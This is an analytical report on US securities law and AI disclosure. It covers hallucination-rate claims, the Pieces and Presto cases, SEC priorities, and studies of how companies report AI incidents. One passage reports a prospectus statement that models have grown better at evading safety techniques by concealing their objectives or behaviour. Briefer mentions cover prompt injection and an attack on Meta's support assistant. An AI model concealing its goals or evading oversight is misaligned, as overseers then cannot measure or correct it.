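A company that never mentions reliability is therefore fairly safe from a 10b-5(b) suit over its error rate, but few AI companies are that quiet. If the summariser's maker tells investors that its safeguards "remove most hallucinations" but omits that 100,000 faulty summaries a year still reach hospitals, it has told a half-truth, which the rule does cover.

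Phrasing a claim as an opinion doesn't necessarily protect the company. In *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. "We believe our summaries are highly reliable" suggests that somebody has checked. If nobody has, or if testing showed otherwise, the company could face a legal claim over the statement even if its managers sincerely believe it.

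### Warning of a risk that has already happened

A warning can be a half-truth if the problem it warns of has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports saying that its risk factors, which described such problems only as things that could happen, hadn't materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed shareholders to sue over the reports.

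The same court went further in 2023. Facebook's annual report for 2016 had warned that outsiders could improperly obtain and misuse users' data. Shareholders alleged that Facebook already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The court held that the warning could be misleading even if Facebook didn't yet know how much harm would follow. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, then dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it.

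Both decisions came early in the litigation, when judges assume that the shareholders' allegations are true, so neither is a finding of fraud. Other courts have been more lenient. In a 2015 decision that doesn't bind later cases, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future, from which readers can't learn whether a risk has already materialised. But several of the largest AI developers are based in California, so the Ninth Circuit's view matters most to them.

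The statement "our models may produce inaccurate output" is probably not misleading on its own, although read literally it presents something that happens every day as a possibility. An ordinary reader takes "may" here to mean "sometimes do", as in "trains may run late". Everybody knows that language models make mistakes, whereas investors didn't know about the particular data leaks at Google and Facebook.

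That defence gets weaker as the sentence gets more specific. "Inaccurate output may cause customers to end their contracts" is much closer to the Facebook warning if a large hospital has already left for that reason. So is "may expose us to legal claims" if patients are already suing the company. "In rare cases, our models may produce inaccurate output" carries a different risk because it implies a frequency, and the summariser's rare cases come to about 270 a day. A company can avoid most of this trouble by writing "our models produce inaccurate output" and saying what has already happened as a result.

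### Does a company have to disclose a rate that it knows?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The company knows how often its product gives users confidently false output.
2. That rate is material.
3. Either a rule requires the company to disclose the rate, or its other statements mislead without it.
4. A general warning about errors doesn't do the job.

If all four are true, the company must publish the rate. Each of them is open to dispute.

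An error rate depends on which questions are asked and what total the errors are divided by, so a company can object that it doesn't know "the" rate. But companies report many figures that depend on definitions, so it should define the rate carefully rather than withhold it. More worryingly, a duty to disclose known rates rewards companies for not testing. Section 11 counteracts this a little, because directors of a medical software company who never asked how often the product was wrong would struggle to use the reasonable-grounds defence.

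Materiality depends on the business, as the furniture maker example shows. Investors may well have priced in the fact that models make mistakes, as a company might argue, but they can't have priced in a particular error rate that nobody has told them. The argument is stronger for a developer that already publishes detailed results in a system card, since those results are arguably part of the total mix of information. Even then, a closed-book score on trivia questions is weak evidence of how often a product that reads medical records makes errors.

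The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the company has a duty to speak. Items 105 and 303 require companies to disclose risks and trends, which a company can often describe in words without giving figures. If it makes no claims about reliability, there may also be no half-truth to correct. But companies that sell accuracy tend to advertise it, and a claim such as "highly accurate" can create that duty.

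A reader who sees only a general warning that a model "may make mistakes" can't tell whether the error rate is 0.1% or 10%. A more specific warning in words, such as "Errors are common enough that a clinician must check every summary", may give an investor most of the information that matters, and it is less likely to mislead than a precise figure from the wrong benchmark.

The argument therefore works for a company like the summariser, which depends on accuracy, promotes it and knows its error rate is higher than customers would expect. It doesn't establish that every company must publish every rate it measures. The law is much stricter once a company chooses to publish one.

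### Pieces Technologies

The best-known case about an advertised hallucination rate arose under consumer law, not securities law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical summaries in hospitals' electronic records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had announced a total of more than 5.4 million summaries. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) says that Pieces advertised "critical" and "severe" hallucination rates of less than 0.001% and less than 1 per 100,000, which are the same rate.

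If the rate was per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54 severe errors. When the clinicians checked consultation notes written by a different language model, they found major inventions in about 0.65% of sentences, more than 600 times Pieces' figure. The tasks and definitions differed, so this doesn't prove Pieces wrong, but it suggests that its figure depended heavily on what it meant by "severe".

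Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the company under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) links the investigation to the company's advertising claims about accuracy. Paxton's office concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. In late August 2024, the two sides asked a court to approve a settlement (Rangel, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, 2024), and Paxton announced it on 18 September.

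The settlement imposed no fine, and Pieces denied any violation. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) sets out the terms. Whenever Pieces uses a metric or benchmark to market its products, it must clearly disclose two things:

- what the metric means and how Pieces defines it;
- the method or procedure Pieces used to calculate it.

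Alternatively, Pieces can hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The company must not misrepresent its products' accuracy, its testing methods or the definitions of its metrics. It must also tell customers about the types of data and models it used in training, the products' intended purpose, and any limitations it knows or reasonably could know about, including the risk of inaccurate output injuring patients. These duties last five years, although Pieces says the state can release it after one.

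Pieces disputes the state's account. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), it said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately, using an independently developed system that classifies errors by severity. It added that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. That is a fair point, but it supports the state's remedy, because without a shared definition a hospital can't interpret a "severe hallucination rate" unless the seller explains it.

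The settlement has the same weakness as the law on half-truths. Pieces must explain a metric only when it uses one, so it could comply by dropping the numbers and calling its product reliable in general terms, as long as that isn't misleading too. Hospitals would then know less than before. Pieces must also disclose known limitations whether or not it advertises a rate, which reduces this problem.

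### Presto Automation

The SEC's case against Presto Automation concerned a rate the company reported in filings for investors. Presto sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, and went public in September 2022 by merging with a listed shell company. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), describes three misleading claims.

Presto called the speech technology its own, but until September 2022 another company owned and operated the technology in every unit Presto had installed commercially.

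In five registration statements between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto also claimed that its product eliminated human order taking. In the first version of its own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders.

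The claim most relevant to hallucination rates was about a percentage. Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer, and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It was counting orders that restaurant staff didn't have to deal with, even if workers abroad had stepped in, but readers naturally assumed that the software had completed these orders alone. Presto later disclosed that, even by its own definition, its own technology averaged only 85% across all restaurants.

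Several executives had seen the problem, and one wrote in January 2023 that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected its filings between October and December 2023, after it learned of the SEC's investigation.

The SEC relied partly on an analyst who covered Presto's shares to show that the statements were material. The analyst had understood the rates to mean no human involvement of any kind, and knowing the truth would have mattered to the analyst's rating of the shares. In a case about hallucination rates, the SEC could similarly ask analysts how they had understood the published rate.

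The SEC found that Presto had violated Section 17(a)(2), for which negligence is enough, and the rules requiring accurate reports. It also found that Presto had no established process for drafting, reviewing or approving its periodic and current reports. Presto agreed to a cease-and-desist order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning. Presto paid no penalty, which Gunderson Dettmer attributes to the company's poor finances, cooperation and improved disclosures. The firm believes this was the SEC's first case against a public company for "AI-washing", or exaggerating claims about AI.

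An AI company could easily make the same mistake with an error rate. The medical summariser's model writes a false statement into 1% of summaries, and hospital staff correct 95% of those summaries. The company could truthfully say that 99.95% of summaries end up free of false statements. But it would be presenting its customers' corrections as the accuracy of its software, much as Presto did with the work of the people who entered its orders.

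Presto also passed on its supplier's figures without independently verifying them or disclosing their source. A company that builds a product on another developer's model and quotes an error rate from that developer's system card should at least say whose figure it is and which system it describes.

### The SEC's position in late 2026

The Presto order came on 14 January 2025, days before the SEC's leadership changed. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) describes AI-washing as one of the top priorities of the outgoing chair, Gary Gensler, so companies might have expected the new leadership to make it a lower priority.

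It hasn't, at least in public. David Woodcock, who became director of enforcement in May 2026, said on 30 October that the SEC is examining what AI companies disclose (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). He said that the main concern is accurate disclosure of material information, and that "enforcement will be present" where companies fail to provide it. He spoke at a time when investors feared a bubble and circular deals between AI companies, so error rates may not be a high priority. In November, Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reported that the agency is also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

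The SEC is bringing fewer enforcement actions. It counted 348 in the year to September (SEC, 2026), down from 456 the year before and 583 the year before that (WilmerHale, *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One*, 2026). WilmerHale still warns clients not to read the decline as lower risk, partly because it expects the SEC's own use of AI to speed up investigations. The agency is concentrating on fraud and serious harm to investors. *SEC's Enforcement Director Delivers First Public Remarks* (Magee and Kernisky, 2026) reports that the approach of Woodcock, the enforcement director, includes some tolerance for honest mistakes.

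The SEC is therefore unlikely to pursue a company that measures its error rate carefully and gets it slightly wrong. It is much more likely to pursue one whose executives know that a published rate misleads investors, as Presto's executives did. Private lawsuits don't depend on the SEC's priorities, though, and a company can be liable under Section 11 even for an honest mistake.

The SEC's leaders also want shorter risk factors. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that one of their ideas is a standard set of baseline risks. If "AI output may be inaccurate" became one of these, companies could stop repeating it and investors would lose nothing. The change would do harm only if companies used the standard sentence in place of information about their own products.

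### When filings contradict reports under state laws

Companies increasingly have to describe the same models to other authorities. No federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). States have begun to require such disclosure, and Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that investors' lawyers will compare the resulting reports with securities filings.

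New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model. A system card can serve as that report. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days to report them. A Connecticut law requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of what staff have reported anonymously about catastrophic risks.

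Most of these duties concern catastrophes, not an invented court case or a wrong dosage in one summary. Conflict over ordinary false output is most likely to arise from the system card. Suppose a developer's card reports that its model answered 40% of hard factual questions wrongly, while its prospectus calls the model "highly reliable". Both could be defensible, since the questions were hard and customers use the model with search. But an investor who lost money would compare the two documents, and the developer would have to explain why the prospectus didn't give those reasons.

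A lawsuit over driverless cars shows how such a comparison works. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, while federal and state rules required it to report what had happened. According to Pao and colleagues, a federal court in Michigan measured the public statements against the regulatory record. In March 2025 it found the gaps large enough to support allegations that the statements were false and that the defendants had the state of mind that fraud requires, so key claims could proceed.

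The court also distinguished between two descriptions of the cars. It dismissed the complaint about "fully driverless", which investors would have understood to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. It let the complaint about "Level 4 autonomy" go ahead because an engineering standard defines that term, so a court can check whether the claim is true.

"Hallucination rate" has no such standard definition, so it is harder to prove that a stated rate is false. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use each term consistently in all their documents, and to prefer plain, non-technical language in public because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. The advice about consistency is sound. Preferring untestable language makes sense for a company that wants to avoid lawsuits, but investors need a figure precise enough to test.

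## What company filings say about false output

Most large US companies now warn investors about AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. But these warnings can cover risks from lawsuits to hacking, and they often mention false output in only a word or two.

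### The wording of the warnings

SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its 2026 registration statement, lists hallucinations among the risks of AI. Allmendinger and colleagues reprint passages from the filings of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Snap. The table quotes the words in each passage that come closest to describing false output. None of the passages gives an error rate.

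| Filing | Words about false output | Possible or past? | Safeguards in the same passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, registration statement, 2026 | "hallucinations, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" | a present risk, no past case | security measures, monitoring, incident response |
| Alphabet, annual report, February 2025 | "inaccuracies" | possible ("may give rise to") | spending on development, testing and maintenance |
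| Microsoft, annual report, August 2019 | "AI algorithms may be flawed" | possible | none |
| Meta, annual report, January 2026 | "errors, and other issues related to AI agents" | a present risk, no past case | systems to protect data and detect breaches |
| Snap, quarterly report, October 2023 | "outputs that are harmful, misleading, inaccurate, or biased" | possible ("if") | none |

SpaceX's sentence comes from a risk factor about hacking and computer failures. It presents hallucination as a danger to the company's own systems and data, alongside prompt injection, in which planted instructions hijack a model. The safeguards described there are aimed at attackers and would not help someone who gets a false answer from Grok. The sentence is almost identical to one in Meta's January report, except that SpaceX's version includes "hallucinations". Because a social network and a rocket company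 can both use this wording, an investor can learn little from it about either company's models.

SpaceX is far more direct about its rockets. One risk factor begins "We have experienced, and will likely continue to experience, launch delays and failures", and mentions lost payloads and a destroyed launch pad. Satter, Wang and Dastin quote SpaceX as saying that loss of access to some markets "has occurred in the past" over sexual images that people allegedly made with its AI products.

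SpaceX's initial S-1 filing is vaguer about false output from Grok. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) quotes a warning that Grok's "Spicy" mode brings "heightened risks", including "misinformation or deceptive outputs". According to Gizmodo, this mode lets users generate sexual images and videos, so the warning seems to be mainly about fabricated pictures, not wrong answers to ordinary questions.

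Alphabet barely changed its description of AI risks between its annual reports of January 2024 and February 2025. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student who had asked for homework help to die. The later report added one AI risk, violation of rights of publicity, and still mentioned "inaccuracies" without elaboration. Alphabet promises to invest "significant resources" in developing, testing and maintaining its products, and concedes that it may not catch every failure in advance. But an investor can't tell from this what share of errors the testing removes.

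Microsoft warned in August 2018 that "AI algorithms may be flawed." It was the first company in Allmendinger and colleagues' data to warn of false or misleading information. The same sentence appeared in its January 2023 filing, which was still current when its search chatbot, Bing Chat, hallucinated in long conversations. Microsoft deserves some credit for foresight, but the sentence was equally true before and after it released a chatbot that invented things.

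In January 2026, Meta wrote that its AI work "may introduce" risks and vulnerabilities that it had not fully mitigated. In its quarterly report of 30 April, it changed this to "have introduced", a small revision that few companies make. On 17 April, hackers had begun getting Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses. The revised passage mentions neither Instagram nor the assistant, and the timing alone doesn't show that the attack prompted the change. The passage concerns security, not false answers, but it shows that a company can easily replace "may" with "have".

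Snap's annual report of February 2023 did not mention any harm from AI. In August, a glitch made its chatbot, My AI, post an unintelligible image to users' feeds, and in October Snap added the warning in the table. In the same passage, Snap stated as a fact that the UK's privacy regulator was investigating My AI, but said only that inaccurate output would matter "if" it happened.

In these examples, companies report investigations and wrecked rockets as facts but describe false output only as a possibility. This can matter legally, because a warning that something could happen may mislead investors if it has already happened. Investors also learn less, because a company that says false output may occur doesn't have to say how often it does.

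### Who gets numbers and who gets warnings

Anthropic's prospectus has an unusually long list of risks, which Chakravorti (2026) counts at 69,800 words in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. The passages journalists have quoted are mostly about larger dangers than a wrong answer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports warnings about models acting against human wishes, criminals misusing them, and a catastrophe too expensive for the whole insurance industry to cover. Ortutay lists the spread of dangerous misinformation among the risks. Neither Nolan nor Ortutay quotes an error rate or a passage on everyday factual errors, but the filing may still include them, because journalists quote what they consider newsworthy.

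One passage does bear on error rates. According to Nolan, Anthropic states that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". A published rate of a model's false reports about its own work can include only those the developer detects, so if models get better at concealment, a falling rate could partly reflect weaker detection.

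Anthropic also warns consumers in its terms that outputs "may contain material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate" because of their detail or specificity, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms of use. This plainly describes confidently false output, and it is more useful than Alphabet's "inaccuracies" because it makes clear that a detailed answer may be wrong. But like other general warnings, it doesn't indicate how often the answers are wrong.

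The system cards contain the numbers, such as the rates of dishonest coding summaries for Claude Fable 5 (4.6%) and the older Sonnet 4.6 (65.2%). Those figures would be very useful to an engineer choosing between the two models, but a consumer who read only the terms would not know that the models differed.

Investors can also read the system cards, but they would have to judge which of many tests resembles the work customers pay for. The documents probably differ because they serve different purposes. Terms of use and risk factors help protect a company from claims, and a general warning does that without giving a number that could later prove wrong. A system card has to persuade technical readers who compare models by their scores.

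### Tracing incidents into filings

A few examples can't show how common these habits are. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with harms that had already happened and systematically checked whether the companies involved had told their investors.

The researchers used the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, which had 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. They matched 307 of these to a US-listed company that had developed or used the AI system. Most of the others involved private companies, people, unnamed organisations, or organisations that the researchers could not confidently identify. The 307 incidents involved 21 companies, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238 of the incidents.

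For each incident, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after it, using terms for the event, the type of technology and the type of harm. They also read the sections on risk factors and legal proceedings in the next annual report, and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
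|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the technology or the harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language was often only loosely relevant. For 194 of the 278 incidents, it matched either the technology or the harm, but not both. For example, this group could include a company whose chatbot had defamed someone but which warned only that its chatbots might infringe copyright.

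Most of the seven incidents in the top two rows had consequences that companies must report anyway. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that relied on an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary. Most of the others involved lawsuits or official investigations. Zillow's case suggests that companies will discuss a failed algorithm in some detail once the losses appear in their accounts.

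The sample included 57 errors by generative AI, the group most relevant to false output, and none appears in the top two rows. That could be chance, because companies disclosed so few incidents of any kind. If the seven in those rows had been drawn at random from the 307, there would be about a 23% chance that none was a generative-AI error. Another group of 70 incidents, involving misinformation or other harmful content, also had none in those rows. If the groups don't overlap, the chance of a random draw missing both is about 2%. This suggests that companies are less likely to disclose errors of content than incidents such as car crashes, although choosing the two groups after seeing the results makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

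Chincholikar and Chawla also checked for disclosures they had missed. They read all the relevant filings in full for 40 incidents from the bottom two rows and found no missed disclosures. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, they conclude that the true share of missed disclosures could be as high as about 7%. That limit is a little too low, because half of the 40 incidents came from the small group with no related language. The other 20 came from the 278 incidents with general language, where a vague reference would be easier to overlook, and finding no misses in 20 is compatible with a rate of up to about 14%. Even at that rate, companies would have disclosed only about 15% of the 307 incidents or their legal consequences.

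A second coder independently classified 68 of the incidents and agreed with the first on 85%. But the two disagreed about all three incidents in the second row, so that category is unreliable. Companies disclosed between five and seven incidents in any specific way, depending on how those three are classified.

### Tracing kinds of risk into filings

Investors may not need to hear about every incident if the company has already warned them about that kind of incident. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by comparing each incident with the company's filings before and after it.

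The study combined three public databases into 9,001 incidents and kept the 1,901 for which a company had filed an annual report before the incident and another periodic report after it. It sorted the incidents and passages from risk factors into the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, one of which is "false or misleading information". Language models did most of the sorting, and their labels agreed closely with a person's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. An incident counted as disclosed if the next filing covered the same kind of risk, or if the company reported the incident itself.

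For half of the incidents, the company did not warn of that kind of risk either before or after the incident. Companies disclosed the risk of false or misleading information more often. It belongs to a group of risks for which between 30% and 42% of incidents went undisclosed. The study treats wider damage to public knowledge as a separate risk, which companies disclosed for none of 65 incidents. A filing might therefore warn that a chatbot can be wrong without mentioning what happens when millions of people read its errors.

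The most striking change over time is in system failures, a category that combines false or misleading information with unreliable systems and security weaknesses. Companies had not disclosed the kind of risk involved in 61% of these incidents from 2016 to 2019, compared with 19% from 2024 to 2026.

Much of this apparently large improvement in candour consists of general sentences. In the early period, every disclosed system failure involved Tesla, which described crashes with its driver-assistance feature switched on. In the later period, 165 of the 307 disclosed failures involved Alphabet, whose filings rely heavily on the list that includes "inaccuracies". That one word can count as disclosure for any number of false answers from any Alphabet product. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models check a sample of matches, one classified only 5 of Alphabet's 27 as having a passage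 about the same kind of system or use.

The timing also suggests that companies were responding more to the general discussion of AI than to their own mistakes. The share of companies in the study that warned of any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 46% two years later. A company started warning about a kind of risk within a year of suffering an incident of that kind in only 6% of cases.

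Tesla had warned of the relevant kind of risk before 93% of its incidents, Alphabet before 44%, Meta before 41% and Amazon before only 5% (8 of 150). Companies that supplied the AI system had warned beforehand in 58% of cases, compared with 24% for companies that only used someone else's. An investor in a bank or retailer that uses another company's model is therefore less likely to find a relevant warning than an investor in the model's developer.

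Companies that had already warned investors about a kind of risk rarely told them more about it after an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues found 845 incidents where the company's filings warned of that kind of risk both before and after. The company left the warning unchanged in 378 of them, and in another 368 it made changes that added nothing about the risk. Companies themselves reported only 33 of all 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

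### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies' findings are compatible because they measure different things. Chincholikar and Chawla's headline figure, that companies disclosed about 2% of incidents, counts only filings that identify the event or its legal consequences. Allmendinger and colleagues' finding that companies disclosed half requires only a warning about that kind of risk.

If Google's search summaries gave false medical advice that made the news, Alphabet's next annual report might repeat that its AI efforts may give rise to "inaccuracies". Under their rules, Allmendinger and colleagues would count the incident as disclosed, while Chincholikar and Chawla, under theirs, would group it with the 278 incidents that received only general language.

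When the two studies ask the same question, their answers are close.

| | Chincholikar and Chawla | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents studied | 307 | 1,901 |
| Company reported the incident | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Company disclosed only a legal consequence | 1.0% | not measured separately |
| Company gave only a warning of a related kind | 90.6% | 48% |
| Company disclosed nothing related | 7.2% | 50% |

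The large gap in the fourth row comes mainly from different matching rules. Chincholikar and Chawla accept a warning that matches either the technology or the harm. If they required both, their 90.6% would fall to 27%. Allmendinger and colleagues' 48% is between those figures, roughly as expected from a rule that uses only the kind of harm but divides it into finer categories.

The two studies' agreement on the second row is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be, because both use the AI Incident Database. If journalists tend to cover incidents that companies don't report, both percentages would be too low.

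### What the studies leave open

Neither study measures what share of their false output companies disclose. An error enters an incident database only if it attracts attention, usually from the press. If a product answers ten million questions a day and is wrong 1% of the time, it gives 100,000 false answers a day, and the databases might record only a few of them a year. No filing could describe every false answer, so the only practical way to disclose ordinary errors is as a rate. Neither study reports whether any filing gave an error rate.

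The samples also leave out many of the companies that matter most for chatbots. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, but OpenAI was private and had no filings to check. Anthropic was missing for the same reason, although its prospectus would make a similar test possible in future.

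Chincholikar and Chawla searched only three types of SEC filing. If a company discussed an error on an earnings call, on its website or in a system card but not in those filings, they would have counted it as undisclosed. Investors who follow a company closely may therefore know more than these results suggest.

Neither study shows that any company broke the law, and both papers say so. The US has no general rule that companies must tell investors about AI incidents. Form 8-K has a dedicated item for material cybersecurity breaches but none for AI incidents. A single false answer in a search result is unlikely to be material to a company of Alphabet's size, and a general warning may be all that the law requires in such a case. Whether a particular warning was adequate would depend on how often the company's products were wrong, what the errors cost and what its managers knew, and neither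 study collected that information.

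## What a disclosure of residual error should contain

None of the filings quoted so far gives an error rate, so a company that wanted to publish one would have few examples to follow. It could start from the rules that regulators already apply to other performance figures.

### Existing rules for performance figures

Companies often report figures that no accounting standard defines, such as the number of monthly active users. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020) sets out what should generally accompany such a figure:

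- a clear definition, including the method of calculation;
- the reasons why the figure is useful to investors;
- how managers use it to run or monitor the business.

If the figure depends on estimates or assumptions, the company should consider whether not disclosing them would mislead readers. If it changes how it calculates the figure, it should consider explaining the change, the reasons for it and the effect on the results, and it may need to recalculate earlier figures. The SEC's examples include the number of data breaches, so the guidance covers counts of failures as well as sales figures.

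A chatbot company might report a hallucination rate of 4% of attempts one year and 2% of all questions the next. If the chatbot attempts half of the questions it gets, the two figures are equivalent and nothing has improved. The guidance asks the company to consider explaining this kind of change in how the rate is calculated.

The SEC also says that published metrics should not differ materially from the ones managers use. A company whose directors see a 4% error rate on real customer questions shouldn't show investors a 1% rate from an easier test. But the guidance lets the company judge whether the rate is material. It was already in force when Presto published its misleading completion rates, so it doesn't ensure honest reporting on its own.

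The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose an accuracy figure, but only for high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. *Article 15* requires the instructions for use to declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it. *Article 13* adds that this must be the level that the developer tested the system against and that customers can expect. A score on obscure trivia presumably wouldn't qualify if it doesn't predict how the product performs in use.

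Neither article sets a minimum level or specifies a metric, and "accuracy" alone doesn't separate false answers from abstentions. The information goes to the customer, not to shareholders. These duties were to start in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

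In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that counts as a medical device. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has an appendix on validating performance and an example model card. It also shows how a company could include such a card in the summary that accompanies an application to sell a device. The draft isn't binding, and MedTech Dive reported in spring 2026 that the FDA still planned to finalize it. Tarver, an FDA official, said that developers should validate a device on the population it is meant for. A test on adults' records, for example, would be weak evidence of how well a product works in children's hospitals.

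### Proposals for disclosure to investors

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI to SEC filings in the same way the SEC added cybersecurity. Since 2023, companies have had to report material cyberattacks on Form 8-K and describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks. Under the proposal, a new 8-K item would cover material AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans or an error that a company has to put right for its customers. A new section of the annual report would explain how the company uses, tests and oversees AI, and which outside suppliers it depends on.

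Whether a company had to file an 8-K would depend on how the model's failure affected its business. One invented court case in a chatbot's answer would not need a report, but a false price that forced the company to refund thousands of customers might. Strauss and colleagues also propose reversing changes made in 2012 that help large companies stay private, because these disclosure requirements would not apply to a company that never registers with the SEC.

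One argument for a new 8-K item draws on 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. A language model classified about two-thirds of the filings with readable text as positive news and 18% as negative. Most concerned commercial deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. But the form requires companies to report major contracts and has no item for AI failures, so this pattern is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks.

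The proposal uses error rates as a warning sign. Companies would monitor figures such as the rate of harmful output and consider filing an 8-K when one changes by a statistically significant amount from its usual level. Strauss and colleagues rightly add that this doesn't settle whether the change is material. If a company graded a million replies a month, a rise from 1.00% to 1.04% would be statistically significant, though few investors would care, while a company that graded only 500 could easily miss a doubling from 1% to 2%.

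They believe that the cybersecurity rule has made reports of attacks faster and more comparable. The SEC's earlier guidance, from 2011, was less successful. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies' warnings about cyber risk were less strongly associated with later breaches after the guidance led companies to warn regardless of their exposure. Guidance on AI could also produce standard warnings unless companies were asked for facts that differ between them, such as error rates.

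The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which makes recommendations but not rules, has backed a more modest plan. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* record a vote of 14 to 2, with two abstentions. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies would define what they mean by AI, disclose whether the board oversees it, and report any material effects on internal operations separately from those on customers. The committee cited a count in which 60% of S&P 500 companies considered AI a material risk but only 15% disclosed anything about the board's oversight.

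*SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025) quotes the committee's view that existing parts of Regulation S-K are flexible enough to hold this information. An error rate could fit under effects on customers, but the committee doesn't recommend disclosing one, so a company could probably satisfy the recommendation with a paragraph about its chatbot's new features.

### Harm to people outside the company

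Both proposals are limited to what matters to investors. Suppose false statements in hospital summaries harm 50 patients a year, and five of them sue. Under financial materiality, the usual standard in US securities law, the software company has to consider the five claims and any customers it might lose. Under impact materiality, it would also have to consider the other 45 patients, even if they never cost it anything. Double materiality means applying both standards.

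Allmendinger and colleagues use their incident study to argue for double materiality. Filings covered the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, the category that includes false or misleading information, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They also cite a fall in injuries at US mines, after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, as evidence that disclosure can change behaviour. The EU's sustainability reporting standards already use double materiality, although none of their ten topics specifically covers AI.

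Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to outsiders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. The statement would cover who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. This information would be valuable in any account of residual error, because having a human review every answer offers little protection if the reviewer has only ten seconds for each one.

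The main difficulty is that SEC filings exist to protect investors, so harm with no financial effect does not naturally belong in them. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest having public authorities fine companies for such harm, which would make it financially material. For ordinary false output, a company can partly address the problem without any change in the law. If it defines a severe error by what the error could do to a patient, the published rate covers every patient at risk, including those who would never sue.

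### The case against AI-specific rules

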